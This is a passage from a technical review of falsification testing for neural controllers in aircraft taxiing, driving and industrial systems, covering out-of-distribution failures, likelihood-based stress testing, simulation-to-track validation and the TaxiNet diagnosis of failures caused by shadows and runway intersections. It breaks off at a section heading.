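A counterexample is out of distribution if its conditions are unlike the training conditions. Here, counterexamples at 7.30 am and 7.30 pm are out of distribution. Robustness cannot distinguish between the four failures that the search can find, because the formula does not include the time of day.

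An input can fall within the training range of every feature and still combine them in a way the training data doesn't. For example, the training images might include overcast mornings and clear afternoons but no clear mornings. Instead of checking each range separately, a tester can measure the input's distance to the nearest training example, but has to choose how far is too far, so being out of distribution is a matter of degree.

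A run can also start in conditions that the training data covers and then leave them. If a plane starts 1 m from the centreline and drifts to 6 m, the last images before the failure may be unlike any in the training data. The tester should therefore compare the whole run with the training data, not just its starting point.

When a failing input is out of distribution, the unfamiliar feature may still not have caused the failure. Suppose a simulated car crashes near an orange vehicle, and the training images contained no orange vehicles. The tester can change only the vehicle's colour, to white, and rerun the simulation. If the car still crashes, the colour was not needed for the failure. Engineers usually have to run such checks themselves. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) notes that debuggers can often trace a failure to an internal component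 but give little insight into which inputs or timings triggered it.

### Hard cases

The orange vehicle is a rare but ordinary sight. If the training data contains no such vehicles, the failure is out of distribution. It is still a real failure, because the car will encounter them in its operational domain. Their rarity affects only how urgent the repair is.

Manganaris and colleagues list poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings among the known weaknesses of learned robot policies, but a controller can also fail in the middle of its training range. One reason is that training usually minimises an average error, which can be small even when a few errors are large. If a network misjudges the plane's position by 4 m on one image in 200 and by 0.1 m on the rest, its average error is only 0.12 m. The plane may still leave its band when a run passes through a series of those bad images. Collecting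 more data of a kind that the training set already contains may not help.

Changes in mass, friction or sensor delay are harder to classify because the answer depends on how the controller was trained. TaxiNet's network estimates position from a single image, and a heavier plane produces the same image from the same place. So every image in a failed run could be in distribution for the network, while the handwritten steering program turns the heavier plane too slowly. For a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator with one fixed mass, a different mass is out of distribution even if each observation looks normal, because the mass was part of its training conditions.

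Khandait and colleagues state that throttle and brake can be active simultaneously in the falsification competition's car model, so a tool may press both pedals fully. The model's gearbox controller is not learned, so there are no training conditions to compare this input with. A driver can physically press both pedals, but whether that falls within the operational domain, where the car has to meet its requirements, is a decision about intended use that simulator measurements cannot settle.

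### When the developer does not disclose the training data

Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues a trained version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so they could not aim their search at known gaps in those images. They could still judge whether a counterexample belonged to the operational domain, because that depends on the plane's intended use. They searched what they took to be TaxiNet's normal operating conditions.

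Without the training data, a tester can only suspect that a failure is out of distribution. Failures that cluster around one feature, such as the plane's own shadow or a runway intersection, suggest a gap in the training data. But failures may also cluster because the images are difficult no matter how many similar ones the network trained on, as dim images are. A developer who wants to keep the training images private could settle many such questions by disclosing how many of them show each combination of features.

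Fremont and colleagues drew their first conclusions before Boeing told them how it had trained the network. They then trained their own version and repeated the experiments, with qualitatively similar results. Repeating the experiments guarded against differences between the two teams' computers, but it did not test whether each failure came from missing data.

### The smallest change that causes a failure

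A tester can also measure how far conditions must move from normal before the controller fails. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, describe a system by parameters such as mass, sensor error or the strength of its steering. Let $\delta_0$ be the nominal values, meaning those of the expected system, and $\delta$ a changed set. The controller tolerates $\delta$ if every possible run under $\delta$ satisfies the requirement. The task is to

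$$\text{minimise } \lVert\delta-\delta_0\rVert \quad\text{such that some run under } \delta \text{ has negative robustness.}$$

An outer search proposes a set of parameters, and an inner search runs standard falsification on the system with those parameters. The outer search then uses the result to look for a smaller parameter change that still causes a violation.

Adding the distance to the robustness and giving the sum to an existing falsifier would be simpler, but it can steer the search away from the smallest change that violates the requirement. A change of 0.1 that barely violates it, with robustness −0.01, scores 0.09. A change of 0.3 with robustness −0.5 scores −0.2, so a falsifier that minimizes the sum selects the larger change.

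Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues compared the two methods on six systems, with three runs of 10,000 simulations each. On all four systems where both found violations, the nested search found one closer to nominal. For a car that drives in a circle, the nested search's smallest rescaled distance was 0.102, against 0.143 for the simpler method. For a simulated lunar lander, only the nested search found any violation, at a distance of 0.026. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.296 against 0.299, and three runs are too few to show that these were not due to chance.

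They also tested an extra guide for the outer search. In one system, a car has to drive between two boundaries, and the parameters scale its steering and speed commands. Two changes to these parameters were nearly equal in distance from nominal (0.190 and 0.184) and in robustness (0.130 and 0.125). But the car's worst run under the first change differed more from its worst run under nominal conditions, with a cosine similarity of 0.900, against 0.995 for the second change. Cosine similarity is 1 for paths that point in the same direction. The program treated the lower value as a sign that a violation was nearer in that direction. With this guide, the smallest violating change the search found was smaller on four systems and larger on two.

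These distances measure how far a failure is from the training conditions only if training used the nominal parameters. If developers varied mass and friction at random during training, a technique called domain randomisation, the relevant distance is from the edge of the randomised range. The search gives only an upper limit on the controller's tolerance, because it may have missed a smaller change that causes failure.

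Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that violations close to the nominal parameters matter more because they are more likely to occur. Whether closer violations are more likely depends on how the tester scales the parameters. A large change in a road's friction may be far more likely than a small change in a car's steering ratio, because rain can reduce friction substantially within minutes while the steering ratio hardly changes in years.

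### Searching for likely failures

If a tester has a probability model of the conditions, the search can use it directly. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure instead of the one with the lowest robustness. They point out that in many domains some failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the next lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

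At each step of the simulation, their program chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a change in another aircraft's course. If the disturbances are independent, the task is to

$$\text{maximise } p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_n) \quad\text{such that the run ends in failure.}$$

A reinforcement-learning algorithm receives $\log p(x_t)$ as a reward at each step, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm also receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. This distance guides the search much as robustness would.

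Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that does not use a neural controller. They defined a failure as a near-collision, with two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their program found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, so the 18 per cent is not an accident rate.

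The results depend on the probability model. In some failures, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier warning about nearby traffic that real pilots receive. In a more useful failure, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and flew at the same climb rate, so they did not separate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

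A search rewarded for likely disturbances may also learn to choose only those and never reach a failure, as *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) explains. This is a particular danger when no measure such as miss distance guides the search.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the method to a small neural network that steers a taxiing plane from camera images. In 400 ordinary simulations, the plane was never more than about 1 m from the centre of the taxiway after 20 seconds. The search then altered the image at each step, using a verification tool to calculate which pixel changes, up to a maximum per pixel, would shift the steering command furthest. It found no failure when the maximum was 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but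 at 0.028 (about seven of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image) it pushed the plane more than 10 m off centre.

Julian and colleagues assumed that the likelihood of a disturbance depends only on the size of its largest pixel change. This implausibly makes a calculated pattern as likely as random noise of the same size. When they instead used the most damaging of 5,000 random patterns at each step, with pixel changes of up to 0.035, the plane never went more than 5 m from the centreline. The failures caused by calculated patterns are therefore weak evidence about ordinary camera noise. They did expose a specific weakness, because the altered images were most effective when the plane crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes.

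Even the ranking by likelihood can depend on the units used to measure the disturbances. The failure with pixel changes of 0.028 took 26 steps and had a log-likelihood of −125.8. One with changes of 0.040 took 11 steps and had a log-likelihood of −98.1, which makes the larger disturbance look more likely. These values fit a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01 if the disturbances are measured in standard deviations. In brightness units, each step's density is 100 times as high, which adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood per step. The totals become −6.1 and −47.5, which reverses the order. Testers therefore cannot use probability densities to rank failures of different lengths unless they first convert them into probabilities.

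### Restricting the search to conditions that can occur

Searching over scene features avoids calculated pixel patterns. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) give another reason to search this way in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. What a car's camera records depends on where the car has driven, so a tester cannot choose a realistic sequence of images in advance. Their program instead changes the environment, such as the obstacles around the car, and the simulator generates what the sensors record. Every image then fits the car's movements, but the scene itself may still be one the car would never meet.

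A tester can exclude such scenes by writing the operating assumptions as a formula. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo, 2020) uses the assumption that a driver does not press throttle and brake together. If $\psi$ is the assumption and $\varphi$ the requirement, the falsifier can search for a violation of "if $\psi$, then $\varphi$", which is an input that satisfies the assumption but breaks the requirement.

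The robustness of that formula is the larger of $-\rho(\psi)$ and $\rho(\varphi)$, so it compares pedal positions with, say, speeds, and the scale problem returns. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo therefore also tried a score that puts satisfying the assumption first and lowering the robustness of the requirement second. A third version saves time by not simulating inputs that break the assumption. In tests with 17 requirements, no version was always best, but the two that put the assumption first seemed better on average.

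### From the simulator to a test track

A realistic scene can still produce a failure that exists only in the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked for such failures with a real car at a California test site that the simulator reproduced in detail. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that detects objects with neural networks. In the test, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian, who stopped partway and then walked on, was crossing.

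Fremont and colleagues varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated cases violated this requirement. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a moving dummy: two simulated failures (F), three safe cases close to failures (M) and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S).

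| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Smallest distance in each track run (m) | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 |

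Eight track runs repeated failures found in simulation. Five of them violated the requirement, and in one the car hit the dummy. Another 15 runs repeated cases that were safe in simulation, and 14 of those were safe on the track. A simulated failure was therefore a useful warning. But five out of eight is compatible with a true violation rate anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent, and the uncertainty is even larger because the eight runs covered only two cases.

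The simulated distance predicted the distance on the track poorly. M3 had a wider margin in simulation than S1, yet one of its track runs came within 1.94 m. Some of the variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore re-simulated four track runs five times each, using their actual timings.

The largest gap between the simulated and real paths was still 5 to 11, on a scale that combines metres and seconds. The five simulations of the same run differed from each other by about 1 to 4. If the gap between simulated and real paths were proven to stay below a run's robustness, a safe result in simulation would carry over to the track. The measured gap was too large for that, since the highest robustness among the seven cases was 3.45.

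Replays of Apollo's records pointed to different causes for the six violations. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, it switched between giving way and overtaking, and in the sixth it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. These failures happened outside the simulator, but Fremont and colleagues did not compare them with Apollo's training data, so the experiment does not show whether they were out of distribution. The software dates from January 2019, and the agreement may differ for current simulators and driving systems.

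### False alarms from a badly written requirement

Some of the violations on the track were not near-collisions. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, and its side is 0.95 m from its centre. A pedestrian 2.4 m from the centre can be 0.3 m from the front bumper or 1.45 m from the side, and the robustness is −0.1 in both cases. A requirement on the gap between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian would distinguish these cases.

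A requirement may also leave out a condition that everyone takes for granted. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, tested an autopilot that had to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. Their program learned rules that separate failing inputs from passing ones. One rule was that the autopilot fails if the pilot keeps the nose well down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, the aircraft cannot climb that way, so these failures did not reveal a fault in the autopilot. They add that a pilot could still make this mistake, and that the rule could be the basis for a safeguard.

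Depending on how failure is defined, a search can return mostly accidents that the controller could not have prevented. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk, with a handwritten driving program in control. They counted a failure whenever a car came too close to a pedestrian or to the other car. In all 25 failures that the search returned, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

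One repair is to count closeness only while the car is moving. With $g$ as the gap in metres and $v$ as the car's speed in metres per second, the requirement becomes

$$\Box\,(g \ge 0.5 \;\vee\; v \le 0.1).$$

When a pedestrian touches a stationary car, the value at that instant is the larger of −0.5 and 0.1, so the run passes. If the car is moving at 5 m/s with a gap of 0.2 m, the value is −0.3, a violation. However, a car that stops abruptly in a cyclist's path also passes, so this version removes false alarms but also misses some real faults.

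Corso, Du and colleagues used a fuller set of rules about safe distances and braking to decide whether the car had behaved properly. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, they counted a collision only if the car had broken those rules. In most of the failures the search then found, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In a separate test, they returned to the two cars and two pedestrians, kept the original definition of failure and rewarded the search for finding failures unlike its earlier ones. The search found four failures in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which one car followed the other too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

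## What falsification has found in neural controllers

Researchers have searched for violations in two broad kinds of neural controller: small networks that receive a few measured quantities, and driving systems that interpret camera images. Some of these controllers violated their requirement in the first simulation, while others met theirs in tens of thousands of simulations.

### Small networks that read measurements

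In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compared neural and conventional controllers on nine industrial systems modelled in Simulink, from cruise control to a wind turbine. Each system came with a conventional controller, and they trained networks by reinforcement learning to replace it, usually several per system with different training algorithms.

Song and colleagues began with 100 random input signals. On the most important safety requirement, the two kinds of controller did about equally well in cruise control, lane keeping, a chemical reactor and engine fuel control. Falsification then revealed large differences. They used Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES in Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR (which restarts its search adaptively) in S-TaLiRo. Each optimiser ran 30 searches per controller, with up to 300 simulations per search.

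The table covers six of the systems. Each number is how many of 30 searches succeeded with whichever optimiser did best, and the abbreviations stand for training algorithms.

| System | Safety requirement | Conventional controller | Neural controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the car ahead for 50 s | 16 | DDPG 1, SAC 9, TD3 25 |
| Lane keeping | Error of at most 0.85 for 15 s | 30 | DDPG 0, A2C 30, PPO 30, SAC 30 |
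| Automatic parking | Error of at most 1 for 12 s | 0 | DDPG 30, TD3 30 |
| Chemical reactor | Error of at most 0.5 from 25 to 30 s | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, TD3 0 |
| Engine fuel control | Air-fuel ratio within 20% of its target for 30 s | 11 | DDPG 0, A2C 30, PPO 30 |
| Steam condenser | Pressure error of at most 0.5 from 30 to 35 s | 30 | A2C 0, DDPG 0, PPO 0 |

Eight of the 18 neural controllers in the table never failed in 36,000 simulations each. Only one of the six conventional controllers did as well. Neural controllers were therefore not generally riskier than conventional ones, but their training mattered a great deal. In lane keeping, the DDPG network passed every simulation, while the best optimiser found a failure in each of the other three networks in every search.

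Song and colleagues explain the failures only in general terms. The conventional condenser controller briefly overshoots its target pressure. The parking networks must produce several control outputs and meet several requirements at once, and a reward that favours some requirements can lead a network to neglect the rest. They leave it to future work to trace individual violations to their causes.

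They also conclude that existing falsifiers are not effective enough on neural controllers. The eight networks that never failed are weak evidence for this, since they may have had no violations to find. The engine results are better evidence. With the A2C and PPO networks, Nelder–Mead found a violation in every search, after six or seven simulations on average, while both S-TaLiRo optimisers failed every time. With the conventional engine controller, the S-TaLiRo optimisers found violations in 9 and 11 searches, and the Breach optimisers found none. So an optimiser can miss violations that another finds easily, but this happened with the conventional controller too.

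Robustness probably contributed little to many of the successes. Both parking networks failed in the first simulation of every search, as did the conventional condenser controller. The engine violations also took only six or seven simulations to find. If Breach started with extreme inputs, as it did in the 2019 competition, it found them before using robustness.

Cruise control is a better case for guidance. The search varied the acceleration of the car ahead. CMA-ES found a violation with the SAC network in 9 of 30 searches, after 99 simulations on average. Nelder–Mead found one with the TD3 network in 25 of 30 searches, after 108 simulations on average. Violations seem rare enough there for guidance to help, but Song and colleagues did not run random searches with the same budget for comparison.

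The pole-balancing network that Dreossi and colleagues tested with VerifAI was easier to falsify. It had trained for 100,000 episodes, and a run failed if the cart moved too far or the pole tilted too much, with limits close to the 2.4 m and 12 degrees used in training. The paper's main text describes the search as guided by the training reward, but the plot's caption describes the 1,000 configurations as random samples. Guidance was unnecessary either way, since 38 of the configurations failed. Shi and colleagues also found violations in networks trained by reinforcement learning.

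Counting violations can mislead when a requirement applies only in certain situations. A ship that never meets another ship satisfies every rule about giving way only because the rules never apply, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) therefore reports both the share of encounters in which a rule applied and the compliance in those encounters for its ship-steering policies on scenarios from falsification. Without the first figure, a policy could appear to improve just by avoiding other ships.

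### Splitting the search between the network and the loop

Cameras make the search space enormous. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million brightness values, each with 256 levels, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible images. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) reduced the problem by searching driving conditions and images separately.

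One study tested an automatic emergency brake. A simulated car approaches a stationary car, starting at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m away. Radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, an image classifier has to recognise the car ahead so that the system can issue a warning. The distance between the cars must always stay above zero.

The method has five steps:

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, and use Breach to map the starting speeds and distances that satisfy the requirement. Call this set $U^+$. From any other start the car crashes even with perfect vision, so better recognition would not help.
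2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong, and map the safe starts again. Call this set $U^-$.
3. Compute the region of uncertainty,
$$U_{\text{rou}} = U^+ \setminus U^-,$$
which contains the starts that are safe with perfect vision and unsafe with a classifier that is always wrong.
4. Test the real classifier, outside the loop, on images that match those starts, and record which images it gets wrong.
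5. Return the wrongly classified images to the complete system, simulate it and compute the robustness.

For step 4, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia placed a car in a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than altering individual pixels. They tried 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to predict where the classifier would go wrong. On 300 new test points, the prediction disagreed with the classifier AlexNet in about 9 per cent of cases, and with the newer Inception-v3 in 17 per cent.

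AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, which suggests that its training set had too few such pictures. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia therefore tested a simulated car that started at 25 mph, 40 m from a dimly lit car in the middle of the road. The moving car crashed, with a robustness of −24.60. Since the requirement limits only distance, the car presumably ended up 24.6 m past the obstacle's position because the simulation did not stop it on impact.

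A further test of the crash's cause changed only the other car's sideways position. From a start at 27 mph and 45 m, the robustness was −23.86 with the car in the middle of the road, where the classifier missed it, and 9.09 with the car at the side, where the classifier recognised it. The missed detection was therefore necessary for the crash.

Robustness did little to guide this search. The maps and the evenly spread images showed where to look for the failure, and the robustness value then confirmed it. The search took less work because it left out images that could not affect the result.

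The two imaginary classifiers do not cover every error. A start may be safe with a classifier that is always right and with one that is always wrong, but unsafe with one that changes its answer from moment to moment. In the track tests of Apollo, several violations occurred when the software switched between giving way and overtaking. The region of uncertainty leaves out such starts, so a thorough tester would also search outside it.

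### Pedestrians, parked cars and traffic cones

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) searches the whole driving loop for failures. Its tool, Sim-ATAV, connects S-TaLiRo to a robot simulator that renders camera images. SqueezeDet, a network further trained on images from the simulator, detects cars and pedestrians. A simple handwritten controller brakes or steers away when it predicts a collision.

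In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, crosses in front of the moving car and turns back. The search space had 16 parameters, including the models and colours of five vehicles, the pedestrian's speed and clothing colours, and fog. The car had to avoid hitting anything while it was moving.

Most of these parameters are choices from a list, such as a car's color, so a search can't follow a robustness gradient from one value to the next. Tuncali and colleagues therefore started with a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every pair of parameter values at least once. Even after they reduced the three continuous parameters to four values each, there were about 31 billion combinations, but 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs. They then used simulated annealing to vary only the continuous parameters, starting from the most promising tests.

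A longer study with the same tool, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), gives failure counts. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that relies on its camera alone. Of 195 tests from a covering array, 67 ended in a collision. Simulated annealing, with up to 300 further simulations, found only five more collisions. The annealing started from tests that had passed, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But about a third of the unguided tests failed, so random sampling would almost certainly have found a collision within a few simulations.

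Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable. The car is 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian is directly in its path. If the car starts braking then at 8 m/s², it can stop in time only from speeds up to about 22 m/s, but the search allowed speeds up to 30 m/s.

The study also tested a requirement that the system must not miss or misplace a visible object for a set time and then collide with it shortly afterwards. This requirement failed in 67 of the same 195 tests. Every violation includes a collision, so these must be the same 67 runs, and a detection fault preceded every collision. This suggests that the vision system was a cause, but a car with perfect detection might also have crashed at 30 m/s.

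In another scenario, the car turned left across the path of an oncoming vehicle that ran a red light. The car had radar and lidar as well as a camera. The search found a violation after 58 simulations. The car had misjudged the other vehicle's position, so it predicted the collision too late to prevent it by emergency braking. There is only one such search and no random baseline, so it is unclear whether guidance was necessary.

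The same question applies to the best-known VerifAI example, in which a network missed traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle. The simulated car used conventional line detection to stay in its lane and used the network only to estimate the distance to the cones. When that estimate fell below 15 m, the car changed lanes. Dreossi and colleagues let the search vary the positions and headings of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. They report that guided samplers found failures efficiently, but they don't give the number of simulations or compare the results with random sampling.

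Their reconstruction of the 2017 accident in Arizona is not a finding about neural controllers, because neither moving car used a neural network. The starting positions also came from random sampling, so robustness was not used.

None of these driving studies retrained the network and then repeated the closed-loop search. Fremont and colleagues did so with TaxiNet.

### Errors the loop absorbs, and errors that add up

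Some of a network's errors have no effect in a closed loop, although testing the network on its own gives every error the same weight. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia found three starting conditions from which the emergency brake avoided a crash even though AlexNet failed to recognise the car ahead. From 28 mph and 50 m, for example, the robustness was 9.93. Presumably the radar detected the car in time for the brakes to work.

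Tests of Inception-v3 alone found an isolated error surrounded by correct answers, which someone testing only the network might report as their most interesting result. But the image showed a car 4.88 m away, and at that distance the braking system uses radar instead of the classifier, so correcting the error would not have changed any run.

Small details of a situation can determine whether an error matters. In one of the covering-array tests by Tuncali and colleagues, the network repeatedly failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it in time. Simulated annealing then kept the colours and vehicle models fixed, varied only quantities such as starting position and the pedestrian's speed, and found a run in which the same kind of detection failure led to a rear-end collision. Testing the network alone would not have distinguished these two cases, because the detection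 failure was similar in both.

Other networks do well on average and still cause crashes because their errors cluster. In a second experiment, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia trained a network to recognise cows on the road, and it classified 95 per cent of its validation images correctly. Successive images of the same cow look much alike, so their errors are not independent. If they were, the chance of missing a cow ten times in a row would be about one in ten trillion. When the researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, many of the errors clustered in one corner of the space of possible values. Most of the simulations with misclassified images ended with the car hitting the cow.

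This search did not use robustness to choose images, and random sampling of the same three features would probably have found the cluster too. The closed-loop runs were still needed to show that the errors caused collisions.

Small control errors that are each acceptable can also add up to a violation. In the left-turn tests of the 2019 Sim-ATAV study, one comfort requirement was that the car must not brake hard for 0.6 seconds without a predicted collision and must not release the brakes three times in quick succession. After 232 simulations, the search found a run in which no single press of the brake lasted too long, but the car violated the requirement by releasing the brakes at 5.46, 5.60 and 5.85 seconds.

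Song and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined controllers. One version for engine fuel control switched at random between a conventional and a neural controller every second. One Breach optimiser made it fail in 29 of 30 searches and the other in all 30, although neither had made the conventional controller fail when it ran alone. A version that switched every tenth of a second never failed, nor did one that averaged the two controllers' outputs. Song and colleagues attribute such failures to inconsistent control, which neither controller would show if tested separately.

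### End-to-end driving and robot policies

Many newer driving systems are end-to-end, meaning a network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. In robotics, vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Robustness-guided searches for failures in either kind of system still appear to be rare, although formal requirements are becoming common in research on both.

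Several recent works are related to falsification but are not examples of it. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark that combines several requirements with abstract scenarios, and *SafeManip* (2026) is a benchmark of temporal safety properties for robots that handle objects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compares driving networks using a test method called CCTest and a public leaderboard. A benchmark usually fixes its scenarios beforehand, so a good score gives little information about the worst cases in similar scenarios.

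*STADA* (2026) applies specification-based testing to driving agents. Such testing derives test cases from a written requirement, but it does not necessarily use a robustness value to choose the next case. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) uses temporal logic to give a vision-language-action model its task. The same formula could also serve as the requirement in a later search, which would remove one obstacle to falsifying such models.

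Some of these models choose their actions partly at random, so a tester would have to fix the random seed or repeat each simulation several times. The models are also large, so every simulation takes a lot of computation.

### Easy failures and unpublished searches

Failures were rarely hard to find in the driving studies. Tuncali and colleagues report this for their own system, which had a simple controller. They therefore searched for a more difficult target, called a glancing case, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something. The search minimised the absolute value of the robustness, $|\rho|$, rather than $\rho$ itself. Glancing cases help an engineer find the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and they are less likely to be crashes that no driver could avoid.

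The comparison covered three methods, with 20 trials of 200 simulations each. Uniform random sampling ended furthest from zero on average. A covering array followed by random sampling came closer, and a covering array followed by simulated annealing came closest. Since the last two methods started with the same 47 tests, the difference between them is good evidence that guidance helped locate the boundary, but it doesn't show that random sampling would have missed the collisions.

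The published record probably makes falsification look more successful than it is. Developers of a new falsifier need violations to show that it works, so they have a reason to choose systems that fail. The VerifAI paper presents a striking crash but doesn't report how many other scenarios the team tried. Companies that test their own controllers have little reason to publish the failures they find or the searches that find none. The many zeros in the results of Song and colleagues are therefore unusual and valuable.

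The selection can also work in the opposite direction. Research controllers are often simpler than commercial ones. The 2019 Sim-ATAV study used simplified driving software because its purpose was to evaluate test methods, so the collisions in a third of its tests can't be used to estimate how often a commercial car would fail. To compare controllers fairly, researchers would have to choose the systems before searching, give every controller the same search budget, run random sampling alongside the guided search and publish the searches that found no failures.

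## One full cycle: finding, diagnosing and retraining in the TaxiNet study

Fremont and colleagues searched for failures in Boeing's taxiing system, TaxiNet, and traced their causes. They then retrained the neural network and tested the new versions in the same way as the old one. They also published the retraining attempts that did not help.

### The first search

The search varied six parameters covering the plane's starting position and heading, the weather and the time of day. At first Fremont and colleagues also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because it made almost no difference. They applied the weaker requirement, which gives the plane 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline, because the plane could start well away from it.

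The testers began without knowing which images Boeing had used to train the network. All the published figures come from their second round of experiments, on a copy they had trained themselves, so strictly speaking the figures describe that copy rather than Boeing's original.

In more than 4,000 simulations, the plane met the weaker requirement in only 55 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. A fixed Scenic program sampled the conditions at random, and robustness did not influence which conditions came next. Guidance was unnecessary because, when 45 per cent of runs fail, random sampling finds a failure after about two simulations on average.

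Random sampling also made the next step easier. The runs covered the whole search space in known proportions, so Fremont and colleagues could compare TaxiNet's performance at different times and places. A guided search would have concentrated its runs in the worst conditions. The 55 per cent figure is not an estimate of performance in service, because many runs started several metres off the centreline or at a steep angle to it, which would presumably be rare in normal use.

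### Tracing the failures to their causes

In the analysis, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness of every run against each parameter, and three of the plots showed clear problems.

The plane consistently failed to track the centreline in the early morning, but almost all the late-morning runs met the requirement. Fremont and colleagues attributed the early failures to dim images.

The starting position along the runway made little difference except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the typical robustness fell to about −30, meaning the plane was more than 31 m from the centreline. A yes-or-no verdict would not have shown how much worse these failures were than the others. The airport map showed that another runway crosses at about 1,450 m, and the centreline and edge markings were hard to make out in images from the intersection.

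The effect of clouds was more puzzling. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Bright light was an unlikely cause, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light is strongest. Comparing the images suggested that the cause was the plane's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across the runway during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under cloud.

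To test this idea, Fremont and colleagues fixed the plane's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time. They ran the experiment once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, but stopped fluctuating when they were off. Since nothing else differed between the two experiments, this is strong evidence that shadows caused the fluctuations. The explanations for the other two patterns are less secure, because they rest on how difficult the images look. The researchers could have tested these explanations in a similar way by brightening the morning images or painting a clear centreline across the intersection.

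Fremont and colleagues then asked whether the network or the steering program was at fault. They reran the counterexamples, replacing the network's estimates with the true offset and heading from the simulator. The plane met the requirement every time, so none of these failures would have happened without the network's errors.

That was a good reason to retrain the network, but the test does not rule out other repairs. A steering program that ignored sudden jumps in the estimates might guide the plane across the intersection even with the old network.

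*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, a later paper by He, Yu and colleagues, suggests that the original training images lacked variety in time of day. It studied a system called ACT, which has the same design as TaxiNet and appears to be the same system or a close relative. ACT's network learned from images taken at 9 am. Its success rate was high between about 9 am and 1 pm, lower earlier in the morning, and fell sharply after 1 pm, when part of the wing casts a shadow on the runway. A run counted as a success if the plane stayed within 40 feet (12 m) of the centreline, so the pattern does not depend on Boeing's strict limit of 1.5 m.

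If TaxiNet's training images also came only from the morning, its early-morning and afternoon failures were out of distribution. Those failures were still within the operational domain, because a taxiing plane will certainly encounter its own shadow.

### Retraining with new images

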